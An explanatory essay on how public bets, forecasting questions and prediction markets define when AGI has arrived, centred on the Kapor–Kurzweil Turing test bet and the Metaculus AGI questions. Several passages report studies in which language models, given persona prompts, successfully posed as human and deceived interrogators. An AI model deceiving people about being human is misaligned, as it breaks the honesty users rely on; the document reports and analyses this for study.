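# How bets and forecasting questions define when AGI has arrived

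## What a resolution criterion is and what it has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, about as well as people do it. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition, and for many purposes they don't need one. But people who bet on AGI's arrival, or who publish a probability that it will come by a given year, must write down in advance what will count, because someone will eventually have to declare who was right. These written conditions are called resolution criteria, and whoever applies them and declares the outcome is called the resolver.

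These criteria appear in three settings. A public bet is a wager between named people on published terms. In a forecasting question, many people estimate the probability of an event and are later scored against what happened. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, often one dollar, if the event occurs. If a share that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the implied probability is roughly 30 percent.

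Five platforms host most of the AGI examples, and they settle outcomes in quite different ways.

Long Bets hosts public bets that run for at least two years. Under *The Rules of Long Bets*, the bettors decide who won if both are alive and agree. Otherwise, the Long Now Foundation decides. The odds are always even and there are no partial wins, which the foundation believes forces people to write clear terms. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kevin Kelly, who is involved with the service, explained that the stakes go to charity because of laws against wagering. One Long Bet is the 2002 wager between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil on whether a machine will pass for a human in conversation by 2029.

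Metaculus collects probabilities instead of money and publishes the median forecast, with more weight on recent ones. It compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question. They can decline to give an answer by marking the question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the wording does not fit them. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to pick the answer that fits the criteria best.

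On Manifold, people trade with play money. Anyone can open a market, and its creator decides how it resolves. Moderators correct blatant errors but, under Manifold's guidance, let a poor decision stand if the creator can defend it at all.

Polymarket lets anyone propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute the proposal with a bond of the same size. After a second dispute, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on the answer.

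Kalshi itself decides how its contracts resolve, and in *Market Outcomes* it promises to apply each contract's rules to information from the source that the contract names.

### Definitions that a stranger could apply

A resolution criterion is an operational definition with a deadline and a judge. An operational definition defines a concept by a procedure that anyone can carry out and check. For example, "a hot day" is vague, but "a day on which the thermometer at the town's weather station passes 30°C" is operational. Two people who disagree about whether 29°C feels hot can still use that definition.

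Forecasters have a standard test for whether a resolution criterion is clear. The decision analyst Ronald Howard described it in 1988, in *Decision Analysis*, as the clarity test, and forecasters now mostly call it the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument, but has no judgment, could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. Metaculus asks every question writer to pass the test, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that has trouble passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even after inspecting everything the system ever did, the clairvoyant would still have to ask how to tell one goal from another.

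The claim "AI will match humans by 2030" is less clear. The clairvoyant would have to ask which AI must match which humans, on which tasks, and whether 2030 itself counts.

The test has two limits. First, a question can pass it by being perfectly clear and still be irrelevant, such as whether a certain newspaper will print the word "AGI" on its front page. Second, the clairvoyant knows everything that will happen but not what would have happened in other circumstances, and so couldn't tell us whether a system *could* have passed an exam that nobody gave it.

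### The parts of a criterion

Much of a resolution criterion can be boilerplate. Kalshi's *EVENTCONFIRMED*, a template for markets on whether news organisations will confirm a claim, has a ranked list of sixteen acceptable outlets, a date, and a clause excluding any revision made after the contract expires. The template leaves the event itself blank, and for an AI milestone, most of the difficulty is in defining that event.

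Filling it takes four decisions: which system counts, what task it must do, under what test conditions, and with what pass mark. The remaining five decisions set out how the outcome will be judged: what evidence is accepted, who resolves the question, when the deadline falls, what the default is if nothing happens, and how the criterion can be amended. The table turns the sentence about 2030 into a criterion, using wording invented for this example. Other choices would be just as legitimate, but they would exclude different things.

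| Part | One possible wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| System | One AI system on public sale, the same for every task | A model that its developer keeps in-house; a collection of specialised programs |
| Task | 100 freelance jobs, all of them computer work, picked by lot from a public marketplace | Physical work; projects that last months; managing people |
| Test conditions | The brief, files and time limit that a human freelancer gets; web access; one attempt; no human help | Success on the tenth try; success with an engineer steering |
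| Pass mark | In at least 50 jobs, clients who do not know which is which rate the AI's work as good as an experienced professional's, or better | A system that outdoes amateurs only; a system that is superb at 40 jobs and useless at 60 |
| Accepted evidence | A public report of all 100 results from a body with no financial tie to the developer | Company announcements; demonstrations; users' impressions |
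| Resolver | Three named people, by majority, with named substitutes | The bettors' own opinions; a popular vote |
| Deadline | The test ends before January 1, 2030, UTC | A pass in June 2030, which many readers of "by 2030" would count |
| Default | "No" if no such report appears by March 31, 2030 | A system that would have passed a test nobody ran |
| Amendments | The resolvers may replace a marketplace that has closed with its nearest equivalent, but may not touch the pass mark | Moving the bar once a result is in sight |

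A vague pass mark hides the most disagreement. "Humans" could mean the average adult, a working professional or the best person alive at the task, so two people who make the same statement about 2030 may mean events many years apart. The test conditions are easier to overlook. A model is always tested inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, retries and a time limit, and it can pass in one harness and fail in another.

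A question's writer has to choose whether it resolves by what a source reports or by what is true. Polymarket's *Understanding Resolution Criteria* separates markets that only one named source can settle from markets that rest on a consensus of credible reporting. In its checklist for moderators, Metaculus assumes that a question should resolve to the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise. The checklist also warns against criteria that depend on someone saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. Public figures under pressure tend to choose vague or softened words, and people then argue about whether those were close enough. "AGI" is not a well-defined term, so the warning applies to any criterion that requires a company to announce AGI.

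The default answer often decides the outcome, though it looks like a formality. Running the test in the table would cost money and take weeks of work. If nobody runs it, the answer is "No", however good the systems of 2029 are. Metaculus recognises that a heavy burden of proof makes "No" more likely, and that some questions have the opposite fault, with no clear route to "No".

Amendments matter more the longer a question runs. The discussion in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the simple example of a criterion that relies on a media outlet that later closes. When a source disappears or becomes inadequate, Metaculus tries to find a functional equivalent, unless the question's text forbids it. It is more reluctant to change the meaning of an open question, since people have already staked their scores on the old one. Polymarket may publish "additional context" after trading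 begins, but that context must not change the question's fundamental intent.

All this detail goes in the resolution criteria, but the public mostly quotes the headline. Metaculus asks its moderators to check that a question's headline matches what its criteria cover. This is hard for AGI questions because the headline has to reduce criteria that can run to a page to the term "AGI".

Even nine careful parts don't cover everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column from early 2026, discusses a Polymarket contract on whether Ali Khamenei would lose power as Iran's supreme leader. The contract counted him out if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Under that wording, missing a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator for half an hour might count. The column says that the platforms obsess over such wording and that "you just can't specify every possible state of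 the world beforehand." The resolver has to decide the cases the wording leaves open, so it matters a great deal who the resolver is.

### Wrong answers from clear criteria

A criterion can be applied exactly as written and still give the wrong answer. It gives a false yes when a system meets it but the milestone people had in mind has not arrived, and a false no when the milestone has arrived but the criterion remains unmet.

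The freelance test can produce both false yeses and false nos. If the draw happens to favour short pieces of marketing copy, a fluent system could falsely earn a "Yes" by getting its 50 passes there, even if it failed every bookkeeping job on the list or did the bookkeeping badly for clients who never noticed the error. The test would give a false no if a developer had a stronger system and chose not to sell it. Stricter conditions usually make one error less likely and the other more likely. If the question writer requires a pass in every category of job, a system can no longer pass on marketing copy alone, but one odd category can delay a "Yes" for years.

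Both terms are awkward because they presuppose some idea of the milestone apart from the criterion. Two people who mean different things by AGI can agree that a system passed and that the resolver ruled correctly, yet disagree about whether the yes was false. A good criterion settles the bet between them, but it cannot settle what AGI means.

### Easy to check, or close to what people care about

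Tetlock, in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Rigorous questions resolve within a set time and leave no room for argument, but they tend to be about small things. For example, policymakers want to know whether the Eurozone is stable. A tournament can ask about Spanish bond yields, but it is easy to object that people can learn very little about the Eurozone from them. Some critics, he said, compare forecasting tournaments to a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

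Tetlock's main remedy is the question cluster, a set of small, checkable questions that each bear a little on the large one. For "Will China become more aggressive?" he suggested questions about topics such as naval clashes, fishing disputes, drone sales and defence spending. Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that such events might each have a local cause and together show nothing about the larger question. Tetlock granted that they need not prove anything, but said they tip a debate one way or the other. That modest claim is probably right. Clusters suit forecasters better than bettors partly because a bet needs a winner, and evidence that only favours one side doesn't settle who won.

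He also mentioned asking forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will conclude at the end of the period. The panel's consensus then takes the place of a definition of "aggressive". This keeps the question people care about, but a stranger who repeated the procedure might get a different answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended a portfolio of questions, some easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance, and others more relevant but harder to resolve. In one of their examples, experts in 2015 had nominated three early warning signs for a scenario in which AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040. The task was to find signs that correlate highly with the outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds information.

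The platforms differ on this. Metaculus leans towards what is easy to check, partly for practical reasons. Its guidelines rule out most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, with an exception for important ones. Manifold leans towards subjective questions and lets the creator decide how they resolve. James, one of its founders, presented this as a departure from existing markets' focus on objective criteria, and Manifold's own example is "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" Traders must then forecast the creator's judgment as well as the event. A participant in the discussion of *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful* agreed that the average Manifold market is far too vague, but pointed out that many people would never bother to ask a question if every one needed Metaculus's precision.

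An AI's score on a particular exam is easy to check, but few people care about the exam for its own sake. They care whether AI can do most jobs, and no one has an easy way to check that.

### Three questions for any criterion

A resolution criterion works if it settles the bet or question without dispute, cannot be gamed, and does not go out of date.

When a bet settles without dispute, its wording was clear enough for the people with something at stake. The wording may still have tested for the wrong thing, because the terms may require both sides to accept a yes even though AGI has not arrived.

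Gaming a criterion means satisfying its wording while defeating its purpose. One way is to tamper with the evidence. Somebody altered a respected war map shortly before a Polymarket contract on the capture of a Ukrainian town resolved, and the contract paid out on a capture that, by Astral Codex Ten's account, never took place. In the freelance test, a developer could flood the marketplace with the kind of job its model does best just before the draw. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has much the same effect. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on enormous quantities of text that include old tests.

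A criterion is obsolete when nobody can apply it any longer, or when it no longer separates the cases it was written to distinguish. Long horizons make this likely, and Long Bets sets no maximum term. The freelance test could become obsolete before its deadline. If clients start routinely giving such jobs to AI, human freelancers may leave the marketplace, and there will be no professional's work left for comparison.

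## Writing a test protocol decades ahead: the Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed on a criterion that had to last longer than most. They had to describe a test that other people might run 27 years later, on machines that nobody had built yet.

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) made the first wager on Long Bets, *Bet 1*, putting $20,000 on one sentence: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor is betting that this is true and Kurzweil that it is false. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The detailed terms are more precise than the sentence itself, even about the date. "By 2029" could mean before the year begins, but under the terms a pass counts until the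 end of 2029.

Turing (1950) proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator just has to tell a person from a machine. The test is an incomplete operational definition, because Turing never settled details such as who should ask the questions.

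Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a machine would lack the human body, senses and feelings, and the experience from which people mainly learn. Much of what people learn is never put into words, so a machine that learned from scanned books would never come across it, and a smart judge would only need to ask about it to expose the machine. Kapor could easily imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, though, because he thought it took little more than remembering facts.

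Extrapolating from trends, Kurzweil expected ordinary silicon chips to match the brain's processing capacity before 2020 and scientists to work out the brain's methods by scanning it in ever finer detail. He thought a machine built on those methods could then learn a language and read everything. He also claimed that no set of tricks simpler than human-level intelligence could pass a properly designed test, which would mean that any machine that passed had human-level intelligence.

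Neither man predicted that language models trained largely on text would pass short versions of the test, as they now do. Kurzweil expected brain scans to lead to such machines, and Kapor thought learning from text could produce an idiot savant at best.

### The 2002 rules

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives most of the power to a committee of three. Each bettor serves or names a substitute, and those two members choose the third. If a bettor is unavailable and has named nobody, the Long Now Foundation appoints the person who best represents the views in that bettor's 2002 essay. If the first two members cannot agree on a third, the Foundation picks one and must seek someone with a middle position. These rules suit a 27-year horizon well because the essay can guide the choice of a stand-in if a bettor dies or loses interest.

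Kurzweil, any other committee member or the foundation can call for a test session. Whoever calls it chooses or supplies the computer. A bettor or committee member who calls a session must also find the money for it, except for a final session in 2029. The foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one. For each session, the committee writes a detailed procedure, intended mainly to prevent cheating, and instructions for everyone who takes part, including the computer.

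A session has at least three trials, and each trial runs like this:

1. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, the people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
2. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial.
3. All four candidates try to seem human. None of them has to tell the truth, and they may invent their life stories.
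4. Each judge declares each candidate human or machine. The computer passes the "human determination test" if at least two of the three judges take it for a human.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes the "rank order test" if its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more foils.

The computer has to pass both tests. Without the ranking, any machine would pass if the judges called all four candidates human.

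The bet defines "Computer" and "Human" to exclude hybrids of the two. A Computer can use any technology except a biological human or biological neurons. A Human is a biological person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether an implant or an external computer, and who has not been genetically enhanced beyond the level of people in 2001. The judges, foils and committee members must all be Humans in this sense.

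In 2002 the definition of a Human probably looked like a precaution against science fiction, but ordinary use of language models has since made it awkward. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 83% of the people who signed up for a Turing test in Finland used language models at least monthly. Read literally, the definition might rule out most of the people who would make good judges. The sensible reading is that nobody may use such help during the test, but the committee would have to adopt that reading.

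The two bettors can amend the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either bettor is unavailable. They can make a change only if the rules contradict themselves, conflict with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair, or are not feasible to carry out. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins.

### How a perfect imitator would do

The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass.

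Suppose that a computer imitates people perfectly, so the judges rank the four candidates at random. Suppose also that each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

The human determination test is then fairly easy to pass. Each judge puts the computer last with probability 1/4, and the computer fails only if at least two of the three do. It passes with probability 27/32, or about 84%.

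The rank order test is harder, and the result depends on the computer's median rank:

- If the median is 3 or 4, the computer passes. A foil can only beat a median of 3 with a median of 4, which takes the top rank from two of the three judges, so at most one foil can be ahead. By symmetry, the computer's median is 3 or 4 half the time.
- If the median is 1, the computer fails. Two judges have put it last, so it fails the human determination test as well.
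- If the median is 2, the computer passes only when two foils also have medians of 1 or 2. Each judge has two places in the bottom half to give out, which makes six in all, and the computer and those two foils must take exactly two each. This happens in 18 of the 216 ways in which the judges can choose their bottom pairs, or 1/12. In a quarter of those cases the computer comes last twice, which makes its median 1 instead. That leaves 1/12 × 3/4 = 1/16.

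The computer's total chance of passing the ranking is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, or about 56%. Any computer that passes the ranking here has also passed the human determination test, so this is also its chance of passing the whole trial. A real person in the computer's seat would also fail seven trials in 16, on average.

The table gives the resulting figures for a session of three independent trials. The last column is for a weaker imitator, which each judge ranks last half the time and otherwise puts in one of the other three places at random. This imitator passes a single trial about 30% of the time.

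| Trials the computer must pass | Perfect imitator | Weaker imitator |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18% | 3% |
| At least two | 59% | 22% |
| At least one | 92% | 66% |

The rules don't say how many of the three tests the computer must pass, and a perfect imitator could be very likely to win or very likely to lose depending on that number. If one pass is enough, Kurzweil will probably win even with a machine that judges often catch. If the computer must pass all three, he will probably lose even with a machine that nobody can tell from a person. The committee can settle the number when it writes the procedure, but by then its members may have a good idea which reading helps which side.

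Repeated sessions also help Kurzweil, because he wins if any computer passes before the deadline and he can call for sessions before the final one. If the committee required two passes out of three, a perfect imitator would have a 59% chance of getting through one session and a 93% chance of getting through at least one of three.

These figures assume that each trial starts afresh. It is unclear whether the judges and foils change between trials. If they don't, the judges in the second trial will meet foils they have already questioned for two hours.

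### Passes that did not count

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language, and each conversation reportedly lasted five minutes. People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet.

Kurzweil rejected the congratulations as premature. He thought that anyone could fool naive judges in five minutes, and that the chatbot's persona effectively restricted the conversation, because judges will forgive a foreign child for odd answers. He then tried the program himself and published the transcript, in which it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kapor replied "Not at all" when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough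 to settle the bet.

The bet's two-hour interviews protected it from this kind of gaming more than its other rules would have. The rules let every candidate invent a life story, so a machine could legitimately claim to be 13 and foreign. Kurzweil fairly complained that the persona gamed the test, but his own rules did not specifically forbid it. They only gave the committee a general duty to prevent cheating.

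*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the next apparent pass, which was much more serious. Jones and Bergen had released the main result in 2025. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Some games used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine.

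All the language models got a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games they also got a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With that prompt, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, compared with 36% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so interrogators found GPT-4.5 with the persona more convincing than the humans it competed with. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56% with the persona and 38% without, and ELIZA scored 23%.

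Rao (2026) reported this under the unqualified headline *AI has passed the Turing test*. The bet's rules are far more demanding, giving each judge two hours per candidate. The interrogators here had five minutes for both conversations together, and half of the games had eight messages or fewer. Jones and Bergen point out that Turing suggested five minutes, but Kurzweil's rules list the duration among the details Turing left open and set a different one.

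The study improves on the bet in sample size. A session of three trials under the bet's rules yields only nine verdicts on the computer, so luck plays a large part in the worked example. In the study, GPT-4.5 played 254 games with its persona. A test with the bet's long interviews and the study's sample size would be ideal, but 254 two-hour interviews would be very expensive.

The bettors may not have noticed that they were also leaving the choice of persona prompt to their committee, which writes the computer's instructions. If the committee only asked the computer to seem human, without giving it a persona, the model's success rate might halve. Jones and Bergen don't think needing a prompt undermines a pass, since every AI system needs some kind of instruction and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right, but it makes the prompt's wording part of the test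 conditions, and the 2002 rules leave that wording to three people with opposed interests.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. The interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages but still could not reliably pick out the person. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%. Jones and Bergen suggested that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

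Segersven and Henttonen came closer to that in May 2026. Their Finnish test had no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judge sent each question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, then saw both answers side by side. The model had written its own prompt. The researchers had predicted that judges would identify the model, because Finnish makes up little of models' training text and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Instead, 17 of the 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were right only twice in 23 attempts.

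Still, judges in these longer games asked only about five questions on average, and each participant was judging one person while answering another's questions. The model was also given the length of the human's answer to match, which removed one possible clue. With only 36 games, the result is compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong.

Another experiment had the opposite result. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a test in which people and several AI agents talked in groups, and the people identified the agents with high confidence. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', a giveaway that a better prompt might remove. The models also had no special training for the task. The result is a reason not to generalise from one-to-one chats, but it is weak evidence about what a well-prepared machine could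 do in the bet.

### What has aged

One of the sample questions in Turing's 1950 paper is to add 34957 to 70764. The imagined answer comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, so even then a convincing imitation could include being slow and making mistakes.

To pass a Turing test today, a model would have to hide much more than its skill at arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most often right when they based their verdict on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know, so ignorance had become good evidence of being human. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A system could do every intellectual job better than people and still fail because it didn't feign ignorance well enough, which would be a false negative if the milestone is human-level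 intelligence.

Kapor's favourite questions have not worked well so far. Questions about human experiences or the weather were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games. They suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love, or feeling the wind on their face, that models have plenty to imitate. Kapor may have been right that a lot of human knowledge is tacit, but it seems that a machine can get surprisingly far with the part people write down. An earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, gives him some support. The model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges with an unusual hobby might therefore improve Kapor's chances of winning.

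Honesty is another obstacle, because a machine can pass only by denying what it is, and developers generally train their models not to deceive people. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a high-quality Turing test, one trader argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. The Turing Hotel researchers suspected only that training for safety and honesty leaves recognisable traces in how models write.

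The experiments count against the trader's version. Jones and Bergen used general-purpose models, and a prompt was enough to make them pose as human. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" and said they seem to be really good at it. When Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT 5.2 to suggest a prompt, its suggestion included an instruction to claim to be human if asked. However, keeping up a false life story for two hours under expert questioning is harder, and developers could make their models more reluctant to pose as human before 2029.

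The last problem is finding someone to supply the computer. In 2002 it was natural to picture a team eager to show off a machine it had built for the test, but the best candidates now belong to companies that have no stake in the bet and can withdraw a model or restrict its use. Jones and Bergen had to switch to GPT-5 for their longer games because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Kurzweil could get around this with an open model, which anyone can download and train further to imitate people, but its failure would show little about the best systems of the day.

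### Harder than intelligence, on purpose

The bettors knew in 2002 that their test required more than intelligence. *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002) points out that a machine would have to defend an invented history, which is harder than telling a true one, even for people. An AI would therefore have to surpass human intelligence to pass for a human, and Kurzweil said he was betting on this. Kapor's essay is also mainly about how hard it is to impersonate a person. The Manifold trader who expected Kurzweil to lose similarly concluded that Turing deliberately made the test unfair to machines so that nobody could doubt one that passed.

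This is a good answer to the charge that the criterion is broken, because passing a test that is harder than the thing you want to prove is strong evidence for it. It is a worse answer for anyone using the bet to date the arrival of human-level AI, because a machine could fail the test whether it was far below human level or far above it.

If a machine failed only because it knew too much, Kurzweil could invoke the amendment clause, arguing that the rules conflict with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. But as long as both men are available, Kapor would have to agree to the change, and he would be giving up a bet he was about to win.

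GPT-4.5's jump from 36% to 73% casts doubt on Kurzweil's belief that no simple tricks could pass, because it came from a prompt about slang and introversion, which looks very much like a trick. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't fully explain the result, because in a three-party test the machine must seem more human than a real person, not just plausible. Their reply is stronger for a two-hour test than for a five-minute one, in which style may be most of what an interrogator can judge.

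### Two later versions

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, turned the bet into a Metaculus question. Two years later Matthew Barnett wrote a new question there with a test of his own, asking when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. (Another approach was to borrow the standard of an existing competition, the Loebner Silver Prize.)

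"Long" means the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and human confederates (Barnett's word for foils) have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the confederates do their best to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. Metaculus resolves the question when a credible document reports such a pass, and its administrators decide whether the test was good enough.

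Barnett's test has a lower pass mark than the 2002 rules, but stricter requirements for its participants. Under the bet, the committee picks the judges "using its best judgment" and could choose people who know nothing about chatbots. Barnett requires both the judges and the human confederates to be experts, but the machine only has to beat the least convincing fifth of the confederates. Suppose again that the machine is a perfect imitator and the judges rank at random, this time with three judges and five confederates. Each judge ranks the machine above at least one confederate with probability 5/6, and it needs two of the three judges, so it passes about 93% of the time. The same machine passes one trial of the bet 56% of the time. Barnett's test is better because it is much less likely to fail a perfect imitator by chance.

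The weakness of Barnett's test is that somebody has to organise it, with experts as both judges and confederates, and nobody has a duty to do so. Academics may not step in. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, says that the field largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. The question stays open until 2100, so a machine able to pass could well exist long before anyone runs the test. In October 2025, the community estimate on Metaculus (2022) for the first pass was May 2029.

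Manifold's market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test", so that an AI can count even if nobody tests it. The market refers traders to Barnett's question and to the bet for possible criteria, and its own criteria were still marked as a draft in May 2026. The serious drawback of this approach is that the question fails the clairvoyance test, because even someone who could see the future could not be sure how to resolve it.

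The traders disagreed about how much Jones and Bergen's result mattered. One saw it as strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would very soon. Another replied that this was certainly not a high-quality test, because interrogators who choose the machine as the human most of the time would do better by guessing at random. Both points are reasonable, and the draft criteria don't settle how much weight to give either.

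The market, headlined "AGI When?", drives a large clock on Manifold's AI page. It showed an expected year of 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 by May 2026. The figure is an average, and traders treat the last option as "2049 or later", so money on that option pulls the average up sharply. The rise therefore shouldn't be read as 14 years of bad news about AI. Traders may have come to doubt that the market would ever resolve on a test, or a few large trades may have moved a play-money price, and the clock doesn't distinguish between these causes.

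### The bet in 2026

The bet was still open in April 2026, when its Long Bets page showed no winner. A trader on Manifold asked when the tests would happen. One reply guessed that nobody had planned any, and another said that Long Bets seemed committed to organising one at least in 2029.

Forecasters disagreed about how the bet would end. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. Barnett's Metaculus question gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in October, and in November two other Manifold markets on the same test, listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55%. The forecasters may disagree about what machines will be able to do by 2029, or about whether anyone will hold a proper test and supply a machine that will take it.

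The bet could also end without a test if the two men agree on a winner. Kapor could concede because he thinks machines have become intelligent enough, or Kurzweil could concede because no suitable machine is available. The July market would then follow the foundation's announcement of a winner, even if no computer had completed a two-hour interview with each judge.

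## Combining several tests: the Metaculus AGI questions

The Kapor–Kurzweil bet depends on a single test, so a machine that could only imitate people would settle it. To avoid this, the two best-known AGI questions on Metaculus each require one system to pass all of four tests.

In the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked on January 18, 2020, when someone would publicly announce such a system. About 1,700 people had made a forecast by October 2025. A second question drops the word "weakly" and sets harder tests, and about 1,800 people have answered it.

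| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam-style questions |
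| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each |
| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people |

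These are early versions of the two questions' criteria, which Metaculus has since edited. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the first set, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the second for its own traders.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "The piano didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano, but replacing "wide" with "narrow" makes "it" mean the door. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game in which the player searches an underground pyramid for keys and treasure and dies easily. It became notorious among AI researchers because points are so rare that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no sign that it is doing well.

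The weak question describes its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, while the strict one says only that some humans can pass each test. "Easy" is a slight overstatement, because one of the weak question's tests requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which about three-quarters of the students who take the SAT don't reach.

Both questions also require the system to be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the game or builds the car. The aim is to exclude four specialised programs bundled under one name.

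The weak question resolves if someone demonstrates a system that passes every test, or if the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it can. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The strict question can resolve through a demonstration, a developers' statement, or a vote by such a committee. The answer to both questions is the date when the public first learned of the qualifying system and its capabilities, so a ruling in 2027 could give a date in 2026.

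The developers' route means that this question, unlike Barnett's, doesn't have to wait for someone to organise a test. A company that was sure its model would pass could say so. The drawback is that the company would be judging its own model, so the question relies heavily on the word "credible" to rule out unjustified claims.

### A silver medal from a contest that had ended

Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it a publicity stunt. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal each year. The silver medal was for a program that fooled the judges, and none ever won it.

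*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay from May 2023, reconstructs the format of the finals from archived web pages. The finals had four judges, four programs, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes exchanging instant messages with one program and one human. Every program therefore faced all four judges, for 100 minutes in total.

The essay says that a program had to fool half the judges to win silver, but in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, a judge of the contest says that it had to fool three of the four, for a prize of $25,000. The rules may have changed between years. The threshold matters a lot, as did the unstated number of trials in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. If a machine imitates people perfectly, each judge can only guess, so the machine fools at least two of four judges with probability 11/16 (69%) and at least three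 with probability 5/16 (31%).

The Metaculus criterion makes this worse by requiring a system to pass "reliably". A perfect imitator that entered three contests would win silver in all of them about 33% of the time under the easier rule and 3% of the time under the harder one. The essay notes that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance, but its author didn't know how the contest allowed for this. A sensible resolver would probably look at the success rate over many conversations instead of counting medals.

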